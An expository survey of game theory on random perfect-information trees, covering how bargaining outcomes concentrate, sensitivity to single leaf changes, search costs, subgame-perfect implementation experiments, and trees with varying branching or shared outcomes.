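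For the pie, a much less demanding option is to keep the alternating game and change the leaf law so that its 0.618-quantile is one half, for example by raising each uniform draw to the power 1.44. The outcome then concentrates at an equal split, and its spread shrinks tenfold every 11 levels. But this works only because she can calculate in advance where the alternating game concentrates.

For bargaining sets with an interior, there is no formula for that point or for the speed. Once a player's b-quantile rises above a given payoff, the chance that the player gets no more than that payoff falls at least as fast as in the zero-sum game. However, the number of levels before the quantile passes that payoff depends on the set.

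### What a single leaf can change

A value can be predictable to two decimal places even though a tiny change in the tree would push it to the other side of its target. The reason lies in the win-or-lose trees of *Golden games*, where the loser can usually win by changing a single leaf if the share of winning leaves is at its critical level. Larsson and Babichenko also calculate how much further changes would help:

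| Changes allowed | Share of deep trees in which the loser could win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% |
| 2 | 97.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The first figure follows from a short recursion. A win is safe if no single change can overturn it. Let s be the probability that a win is safe when the winner moves first, and t the same probability when the loser moves first.

If the loser moves first, both branches must be wins for the other player, and both must be safe, so t = s². If the winner moves first, both branches are wins for that player with probability 0.236, and one change can't spoil both. Otherwise only one branch is a win, and it has to be safe. This gives

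s = 0.236 + 0.764t.

As trees get deeper, s approaches 0.309 and t approaches 0.095. The first mover wins with probability 0.618, so the overall chance of a safe win is 0.618 × 0.309 + 0.382 × 0.095, or about 0.227. In the other 77.3 percent of trees, one leaf is enough.

When the share is not close to the critical share, changing a few leaves rarely helps the loser in a deep tree, because all the positions a given number of moves from the start are very likely to be wins for the same player. To overturn the result, the loser has to change leaves below many of these positions, and the number of such positions grows with the depth.

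For a pie with uniform leaves, only the win-or-lose game in which Player 1 needs more than 0.618 is at the critical point. In a deep tree, changing one leaf can therefore often move the value from just below 0.618 to just above it, but will very rarely move it past 0.63. A designer who fills in a few leaves incorrectly will still get an outcome near the target.

This protection holds against changes to a fixed number of leaves, but not to a fixed fraction of them. To guarantee herself the whole pie in the alternating game, Player 1 needs one good branch at each node where she moves, and good results after every reply to it. In a tree of depth 20, which has 1,048,576 leaves, changing 1,024 well-chosen leaves is enough to give her this guarantee.

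### Solving the tree

Backward induction makes one comparison at each node, so the work doubles with every level. This is fast relative to the size of the tree, but because the leaves are independent, players have no short description of the tree to work from. Delattre and Fournier (2017), in *On Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Deterministic Games with Alternate Moves*, consider complete backward induction infeasible in practice except for very small games.

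Players can skip some leaves when their interests are opposed. If Player 1 has found a branch worth 0.6 and sees that one of Player 2's replies in the other branch limits her to 0.5, she needn't examine his other replies there. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025), in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, review how much this saves in trees with independent leaves. For win-or-lose games with two choices per move, the number of leaves a player must read usually grows by a factor of about 1.41 per level instead of 2. At the critical share of winning leaves, the factor is 1.618. Ignoring constant multiples, a tree of depth 20 requires about 1,000 leaves in the usual case and 15,000 in the critical one.

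Continuous payoffs lead to the harder case, because the value a player is looking for is close to the critical point. Even if the number of leaves to read grew by a factor of only 1.41 per level, a player would have to read 10³⁵ leaves at depth 232.

The shortcut is also less useful when both players can gain. Player 2 may have a reply that limits Player 1's payoff to 0.5, but he won't choose it if another reply is better for both of them. So Player 1 can't rule out the branch until she knows more about his payoffs.

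Martin and Stasiński find that whether the structure of the first few levels is enough to determine who will win depends on the slope that sets the speed of concentration. In a win-or-lose game at the critical point, the first levels are enough only if this slope is at most 1. In the alternating game it is 1.528, so players cannot look only at the opening moves and must read the leaves.

Game-playing programs often estimate the value of a position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game many times and averaging the results. In a deep tree with independent leaves, these averages are almost useless for choosing the opening move. At depth 30, the average payoffs after the two opening moves typically differ by about 0.00002, so a player would need about as many trial games as there are leaves to tell them apart.

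Better methods concentrate their trial games on promising branches. Delattre and Fournier designed one that chooses each trial to reveal as much as possible about the value. It competed well with a standard method on random trees of this kind but clearly lost to it at most versions of Connect Four, probably because outcomes in real games aren't independent.

Boige and colleagues criticise the independent model as a test for such programs. They argue that the value of a deep tree is almost certain in advance, so every method merely confirms it. A designer of bargaining games wants this predictability, but it doesn't help the players choose their moves. Even if Player 1 knows she can get a value of about 0.618, she still has to work out which branches lead to it.

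Limited foresight may also change the outcome. Suppose both players can solve only the last 20 levels and choose their earlier branches without regard to what lies below. The part of the tree they reach is then an ordinary random tree of depth 20, however many levels came before. With a tilt of 0.1, direct calculation gives only about a 12 percent chance that Player 1's share ends up within 0.05 of the concentration point, compared with 10 percent for a single random leaf. Depth beyond what the players can analyse therefore adds nothing, and the nearly symmetric game behaves like the coin-toss game.

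If only one player can see further ahead, the other gets a worse outcome because they cannot steer play away from parts of the tree that happen to contain leaves unusually favourable to the stronger player.

### Small doubts about payoffs

Backward induction also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. When the players divide a pie, errors they share do little harm. If both misjudge the value of each leaf in the same way by at most 0.01, the value they calculate is off by at most 0.01, because taking a maximum or minimum never enlarges an error. Doubts about what the other player knows can do more harm.

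Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, show this with a mechanism of the type that Moore and Repullo introduced. A seller owns a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Both know which, but no court can check. The designer wants the buyer to pay the true value:

1. The buyer announces a value. If he says 14, he pays 14 and the game ends.
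2. If he says 10, the seller can accept that price, which ends the game, or challenge him.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller must also pay 9, and each of them gets the good with probability ½.

Suppose the good is worth 14. After a challenge, the buyer gets 8 from buying it, not counting the fine, and 7 from refusing, so he buys. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging a lie and only 10 by accepting it. A buyer who lies ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 after paying the fine of 9 and the price of 6, whereas an honest buyer gets 0. If the good is worth 10, the buyer would get 5 from refusing and 4 from buying, so he would refuse, and the seller doesn't challenge an honest announcement. The buyer announces the value honestly in the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

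Now suppose each of them sees only a signal of the value, and the seller's signal is wrong about 1 percent of the time and the buyer's only 0.01 percent. If buyers were always honest, an announcement of 10 would mean the buyer saw a low signal. A seller with a high signal would trust his more reliable signal over her own and not challenge him. But then a buyer with a high signal could safely announce 10 and save 4. So there is no longer an honest equilibrium in which players never randomise, and making both signals more accurate in the same pattern doesn't restore it.

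Aghion and colleagues then prove that if any game played in stages implements a rule that isn't Maskin monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubts about preferences give it an unwanted equilibrium. The result assumes finite sets of preferences and strategies. They use sequential equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to players who must form beliefs about what they can't observe.

Efficient and symmetric solutions for the pie violate Maskin monotonicity, so any game, including a game of offers, that implements one exactly in the theorem's setting has this weakness. The theorem doesn't directly cover a randomly drawn tree, but once the designer has drawn a tree with physical outcomes at its leaves, it is an ordinary game in stages. If its equilibrium outcome changes with preferences in a way that violates Maskin monotonicity, the same kind of doubt can create an unwanted equilibrium.

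In *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, Eccles and Wegner (2016) reply that these doubts are often unrealistic, because people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else. In their example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or refuses. Some workers have a good alternative and would refuse the low wage. With full information, the firm offers each worker the lowest wage that worker would accept.

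If the workers know their alternatives and the firm is only slightly unsure of them, the equilibrium barely changes. But if the firm knows more about a worker's alternative than the worker does, the worker may take a low offer as a sign that the alternative is good and refuse the offer. To avoid this, the firm offers everyone the high wage.

Eccles and Wegner prove that a game with two moves in sequence is always robust if the players are certain of their own preferences. Longer games are often not robust, because when a player moves more than once, an unexpected early move can change the opponent's beliefs about that player's preferences and therefore about the player's later choices. This can happen at many points in a random tree with hundreds of levels.

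### How people play in experiments

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test of Moore and Repullo's mechanism. Buyers and sellers used it both when they knew the good's value and when they were slightly unsure of it. The mechanism failed to produce honest announcements in a substantial number of cases, even with perfect information.

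The numerical example suggests why a buyer might lie. Lying about a good worth 14 gains him 4 if the seller accepts the lie and costs him 1 if she challenges it. He therefore expects to gain from lying unless he thinks the chance of a challenge is at least 80 percent. Under backward induction, the seller is certain to challenge, but only if she trusts the buyer to accept the good afterwards.

A buyer has some reason to refuse after a challenge, because refusing lowers her payoff by only 1 but turns the seller's gain of 15 into a loss. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that the large fines in such mechanisms do provoke retaliation, even against sellers who challenge a real lie. The theory explained the behaviour they observed once they added a preference for repaying kindness with kindness and unkindness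 with unkindness. They used the revised theory to design another mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency.

*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) uses a different design, with two-stage mechanisms that ask the players to report simultaneously. In theory, these mechanisms still work when there are small doubts about preferences, and they work for many ways of reasoning. In the laboratory, the one Chen and colleagues tested led to more honesty and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms, with and without such doubts, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice.

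The experiments show that people can reach the intended outcome when a game is short and its designer allows for how they behave. A random tree has no accusations or fines, which removes one motive for retaliation. But it requires many more steps of backward induction than the mechanisms in these experiments, and players in the centipede game depart from backward induction even when there are only a few moves.

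## Other trees: more choices, random branching and shared outcomes

A random binary tree needs many moves partly because each move only chooses between two branches. Offering more branches at each node looks like an easy way to shorten the game. For the alternating game this works. Arieli and Babichenko report that with three branches per node the outcome still concentrates at an efficient point, which for a pie with uniform leaves is about 0.68 instead of 0.618. A tenfold narrowing then takes about 7 levels instead of 11, although the trees have about as many leaves. (This speed and the other figures for three-branch trees below come from direct calculation, not from a published source.)

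The games with coins behave very differently. In the coin-toss game with three branches, the outcome of a deep tree is near either Player 1's or Player 2's best point in C, each with probability ½, so when the players divide a pie, one of them gets almost all of it. At depth 10, the chance that one player gets less than a tenth of the pie is already 90 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single leaf.

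### Why a third branch matters

When the players' interests are opposed and there are only two branches, each branch is one player's favourite. With three branches, the middle one is neither player's favourite, so neither ever takes it. Each level of a three-branch tree therefore removes some of the compromise outcomes and keeps the extreme ones.

Arieli and Babichenko state the result without proof, both for the pie and for sets with an interior. Their earlier worst-case argument suggests why it holds in general. Each player's chance of getting close to their best payoff is at least as high as in the zero-sum game, where that chance approaches ½. If no agreement is close to the best for both players, each player's chance must approach exactly ½.

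Adding a small tilt doesn't help. To see why, let p now stand for the favoured player's chance of controlling a node, and let F be a very small chance that a branch gives Player 1 at most x. If Player 2 controls a node with d branches, he can hold her to x as long as at least one branch does, which has a probability of about dF. If she controls it, she can almost always avoid this result. A level that favours Player 1 therefore multiplies F by about d(1 − p), and a level that favours Player 2 multiplies it by about dp. Together, two levels multiply F by

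d²p(1 − p).

The outcome can concentrate at a point between the two extremes only if d²p(1 − p) is at most 1, because otherwise a small chance of a very bad outcome for either player grows as the tree gets deeper.

With two branches, the number is 4p(1 − p), which is below 1 for any nonzero tilt and equals 1 in the coin-toss game. That game meets the condition, but its outcome still doesn't concentrate. With three branches, the number is 9p(1 − p), which is at most 1 only if p is at least 0.873, a tilt of about 0.37. With four branches, p has to be at least 0.933, and with ten, at least 0.99.

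The table shows Player 1's share of the pie in deep three-branch trees with an even number of levels and uniform leaves.

| Tilt ε | Favoured player's chance of control | Chance of almost nothing | Chance of almost everything | Chance of a share in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.67, near 0.631 |
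| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1, near 0.653 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, near 0.682 |

Below a tilt of about 0.294, only the two extremes are possible. Between 0.294 and 0.373, a third outcome between them is also possible, and from 0.373 onwards it is the only one. For small tilts, Player 1 is slightly more likely to get nothing even though the lowest level favours her, because the first level favours Player 2 and the first choice now matters more than the last. With an odd number of levels, the two chances swap.

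A designer who uses three branches can therefore have a predictable outcome or a nearly symmetric one, but not both. The smallest tilt that makes the outcome concentrate gives Player 1 about 0.645 of the pie. Changing the order in which the coins favour the players wouldn't help, because as long as the designer tosses a separate, nearly fair coin for every node, each level multiplies a small chance of either extreme by about 3/2. Arieli and Babichenko conclude that three-branch trees need a different random structure to implement a standard solution.

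This is a minor inconvenience for a designer, who can use a binary tree. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the REF solution is a benchmark for almost all large games, since most real games offer more than two moves at a time. The outcome even depends on how the tree is drawn. A choice among four branches is the same as two successive choices between two branches by the same player. A four-branch coin-toss tree is thus a binary tree in which one coin toss decides who moves at two successive levels, and that alone is enough to push the outcome to the extremes.

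### A random number of branches

The remaining results are all about zero-sum games. They show how players would divide a fixed pie, or who would win, but not whether players who could both gain would reach an efficient agreement. So they don't yet apply to bargaining sets with an interior.

In the trees that Martin and Stasiński study, the players take turns and Player 1 moves last, as in the alternating game, but the number of branches varies randomly from node to node, with at least one at every node above the leaves. Martin and Stasiński prove that the distribution of the value always converges as the tree gets deeper. In the limit, the value can be a single number, as in Pearl's theorem, or one of several numbers, each with positive probability. In special cases it stays spread over the whole range.

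Their simplest example has one branch at some nodes and three at the rest. If fewer than half of the nodes have one branch, the value concentrates at a single point. If more than half do, Player 1 also has a positive chance of getting nothing and a positive chance of getting everything. Above about 59.8 percent, only those two extreme outcomes remain. When 55 percent of the nodes have one branch, solving their recursion gives Player 1 about 0.587 of the pie with probability 0.74, nothing with probability 0.17 and everything with probability 0.09. At 70 percent, she gets nothing with probability 0.56 and everything with probability 0.44.

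The extremes appear because a player can sometimes leave the opponent without any choices. Suppose a player looks for routes on which every node of the opponent has only one branch. From each of the player's own nodes, the average number of ways to continue such a route to the player's next node is

(average number of branches) × (chance that a node has exactly one branch).

If this product is above 1, there is a positive chance that the number of such routes keeps growing. The player can then choose among a huge number of leaves, and the opponent cannot influence the choice. In the example, the product passes 1 exactly when half of the nodes have one branch.

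Outcomes can be unpredictable even without forced moves. In another example, about 78 percent of nodes have two branches and the others have thirty, and the value can end up near more than one number. An arbitrarily small change in these proportions can eliminate some of those numbers.

The value stays spread out if, for example, half of the nodes have one branch, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. At every even depth, the value then has the same distribution as a single leaf. The coin-toss game has this property too, and Martin and Stasiński connect the two cases by merging neighbouring nodes of a binary coin-toss tree that belong to the same player into one larger choice. The players take turns in the merged tree, and each node has two branches with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, four with probability 5/64, and so on. This distribution also leaves the value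 spread out, so taking turns is not enough to concentrate the value if the number of options varies too much.

Martin and Stasiński's test applies to these trees too. Under this test, a player has to see the whole tree to make a good first move if the slope is above 1. Except in borderline cases, the value can only settle at points where the slope is above 1. So when the designer can predict the value, the players have to read distant leaves to find good moves.

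In the example where 70 percent of nodes have one branch, the slope at the critical share is about 0.96. The shape of the tree near the start then usually reveals who will win. In the binary coin-toss game, the slope is exactly 1. There, the coins near the start of a very deep tree almost determine Player 1's share, whatever the leaves turn out to be. But a player would have to study a great many coins. After k levels, the remaining uncertainty about whether she gets more than a given share, measured as a variance, falls only in proportion to 1/k. (This rate comes from direct calculation.)

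### Trees that may never end

In *Random perfect information games*, Flesch, Predtetchinski and Suomala (2021) apply Arieli and Babichenko's random assignment of players to random trees that may be infinite. Chance determines how many branches each node has, which player moves there and a number called the node's capacity. The players see the whole tree before they start. Player 1's payoff is the lowest capacity on the path of play, so she tries to avoid low-capacity nodes while Player 2 tries to lead her to one.

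In the simplest version, Player 1 wins if play never ends. She then has some chance of winning only if she controls enough nodes. Let q be her chance of controlling a node, μ the average number of branches and s the chance that a node has exactly one. Her chance of winning is positive only if

qμ + (1 − q)s > 1,

or in other words if q is above (1 − s)/(μ − s). In one example, a tenth of the nodes are dead ends and the average number of branches is 9. She then needs to control only about 10.2 percent of nodes. If 40 percent are dead ends and the average is 1.5, she needs to control 60.3 percent.

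The left-hand side of the condition counts the branches at Player 1's nodes, but it counts a Player 2 node only if that node has a single branch. Flesch and colleagues explain this by showing that if Player 1 has any chance of winning, she also has some chance of winning without ever reaching a node where her opponent has a real choice. Restricting herself to such routes usually lowers her chance of winning but doesn't change the critical value of q. Forced routes therefore matter here for much the same reason as in Martin and Stasiński's trees.

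In an earlier version of this game, from *Galton-Watson Games* (Holroyd and Martin, 2019), the players take turns. Suppose each node has two branches with probability t and is otherwise a dead end. The tree can be infinite once t exceeds ½, but the player who wants to keep the game going has no chance of winning until t reaches about 0.945, where her chance jumps from 0 to 0.84 if she moves first. With random control, her chance instead rises gradually from 0 as q passes its critical value.

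The two results show that the outcome depends heavily on which player moves at each node. If t is 0.96 and the players take turns, the player who wants to continue can win in some trees. If a separate coin is tossed for each node, she needs to control more than 52 percent of nodes, according to the formula of Flesch and colleagues, so with fair coins she almost surely loses. Her opponent needs only a short run of his own nodes to reach a dead end, and such a run is more likely with independent coins than with alternating turns.

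More branches are a mixed benefit for Player 1. Suppose that every node has the same number of branches and that capacities are uniform between 0 and 1. With two branches and fair coins, Player 2 can almost surely push Player 1's payoff down to 0. If Player 1 controls 70 percent of nodes, going from two branches to three raises the most she can ever guarantee herself from about 0.29 to 0.52, but it also raises her chance of getting less than 0.05 from 13 to 18 percent.

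As the number of branches grows, the player who controls the first node increasingly determines the result. If Player 2 controls it, he can hold Player 1's payoff close to 0. If Player 1 controls it, her payoff is close to the first node's capacity, because she can almost always avoid lower capacities afterwards. Three-branch coin-toss trees already show a mild form of this advantage.

Flesch and colleagues describe a finite version of their model with random payoffs at the leaves, which resembles Arieli and Babichenko's model. The main difference is that the tree in Flesch and colleagues' version has a random shape and may consist of a single node. They suggest looking for a framework that covers both models. They also ask about games beyond the zero-sum case, in which infinitely many players each move once and payoffs are random. Some of these games have no subgame perfect equilibrium,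 even an approximate one, and they ask how often an approximate one exists.

### Different histories with the same outcome

In a tree, every sequence of moves leads to its own leaf, but in many real games different sequences lead to the same position. Cardona-Tobón and colleagues study how this affects the win-or-lose game in which Alice moves first, Bob moves last and each makes n moves. In their main variant, the outcome depends on the exact sequence of Alice's moves, but only on how many times Bob chose each of his two options. If each player moves ten times, this reduces the number of outcomes from 1,048,576 to 11,264.

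The game still has a sharp threshold in the share of outcomes that are wins for Bob, but simulations suggest that it is about 71 percent, compared with 38 percent in the tree. If the outcome instead depends on the order of Bob's moves but not on the order of Alice's, the threshold is only about 16 percent.

| What the outcome records | Share of winning outcomes Bob needs | Proved bounds |
|---|---|---|
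| Both players' full sequences | 0.382 | Exact |
| Alice's full sequence, Bob's totals | About 0.71 | 0.5 to 0.875 |
| Alice's totals, Bob's full sequence | About 0.16 | 0.0625 to 0.382 |

One of the bounds has a short proof. When only Bob's totals count, Alice's sequence of moves selects one of 2ⁿ groups of outcomes, and Bob's moves then select one of the n + 1 outcomes in that group. If Bob's share of wins is p, all the outcomes in a given group are wins for Alice with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. If p is below ½, this probability shrinks more slowly than the number of groups grows, so in a long game at least one group almost certainly contains only wins for Alice. She can then choose the moves for that group in advance and win whatever Bob does.

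The result carries over to continuous payoffs. If each outcome gives Alice a uniform share of a pie, her share in a long game concentrates at the same threshold. She gets about 0.71 of the pie when only Bob's totals count, compared with 0.382 in the tree, although Bob moves last in both games. Losing influence over the outcome can therefore hurt a player far more than moving last helps.

Shared outcomes help a designer by making the game much smaller. If only the totals count for both players, a game with 100 moves each has just 10,201 outcomes. But Cardona-Tobón and colleagues know much less about these games. They prove that Bob almost certainly wins long games if his share of wins is above 15/16 and loses them if it is below 1/64. They conjecture that there is a sharp threshold between these values.

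Games with shared outcomes are hard to analyse because two branches at a node may lead to some of the same outcomes. The branches are then not independent, so a recursion for a single probability doesn't work. For the variants where one player's full sequence counts, the range of shares in which either player has a reasonable chance of winning shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, while in the tree it shrinks exponentially. Cardona-Tobón and colleagues doubt that 1/n is the true rate, so it isn't yet clear how long such a game must be for its outcome to be predictable.

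### Payments along the path

The leaves also depend on one another in the game that Angel and colleagues study, where Player 1 receives the total of the +1 and −1 payments along the path. It is not yet known whether the distribution of the value converges when each node has two branches.

Angel and colleagues prove that it does converge with three or more branches. The limit is usually random, but it becomes more predictable as the number of branches grows. They calculate that the value is exactly 0 with probability 0.49 for two branches, 0.64 for three and 0.994 for ten. Large totals are extremely rare even with two branches. For d branches, the chance that the total is 2k or more in either direction is at most about exp(−c dᵏ), for some positive number c and all large enough k.

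More branches thus have opposite effects in this game and the coin-toss game. When the players take turns and every move carries a payment, a player with many options can almost always find a branch that cancels the opponent's latest gain. In the coin-toss game, a player who happens to control several nodes in a row can use those options to build up an advantage before the opponent can respond.

The binary tree is again a special case. Angel and colleagues prove that with two branches, adding a round to the game leaves each of a continuum of distributions unchanged. In simulations, they give each leaf a bonus of 0 or 2 at random. As the share of leaves that receive 2 varies, the long-run distribution of the value changes smoothly with two branches but jumps from one distribution to another with three or more. In the binary game, payments at the far end can therefore still affect the result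 however long the game is.

Angel and colleagues prove a stronger result for games with at least 15 branches. If we keep the payments on a given tree fixed and let the game last longer, its value almost surely stops changing. The payments near the start are then enough to estimate the value to any desired accuracy. The researchers believe this also holds for three or more branches. Players in such a game could choose good opening moves without examining its distant end, unlike players in the alternating game with independent leaves.
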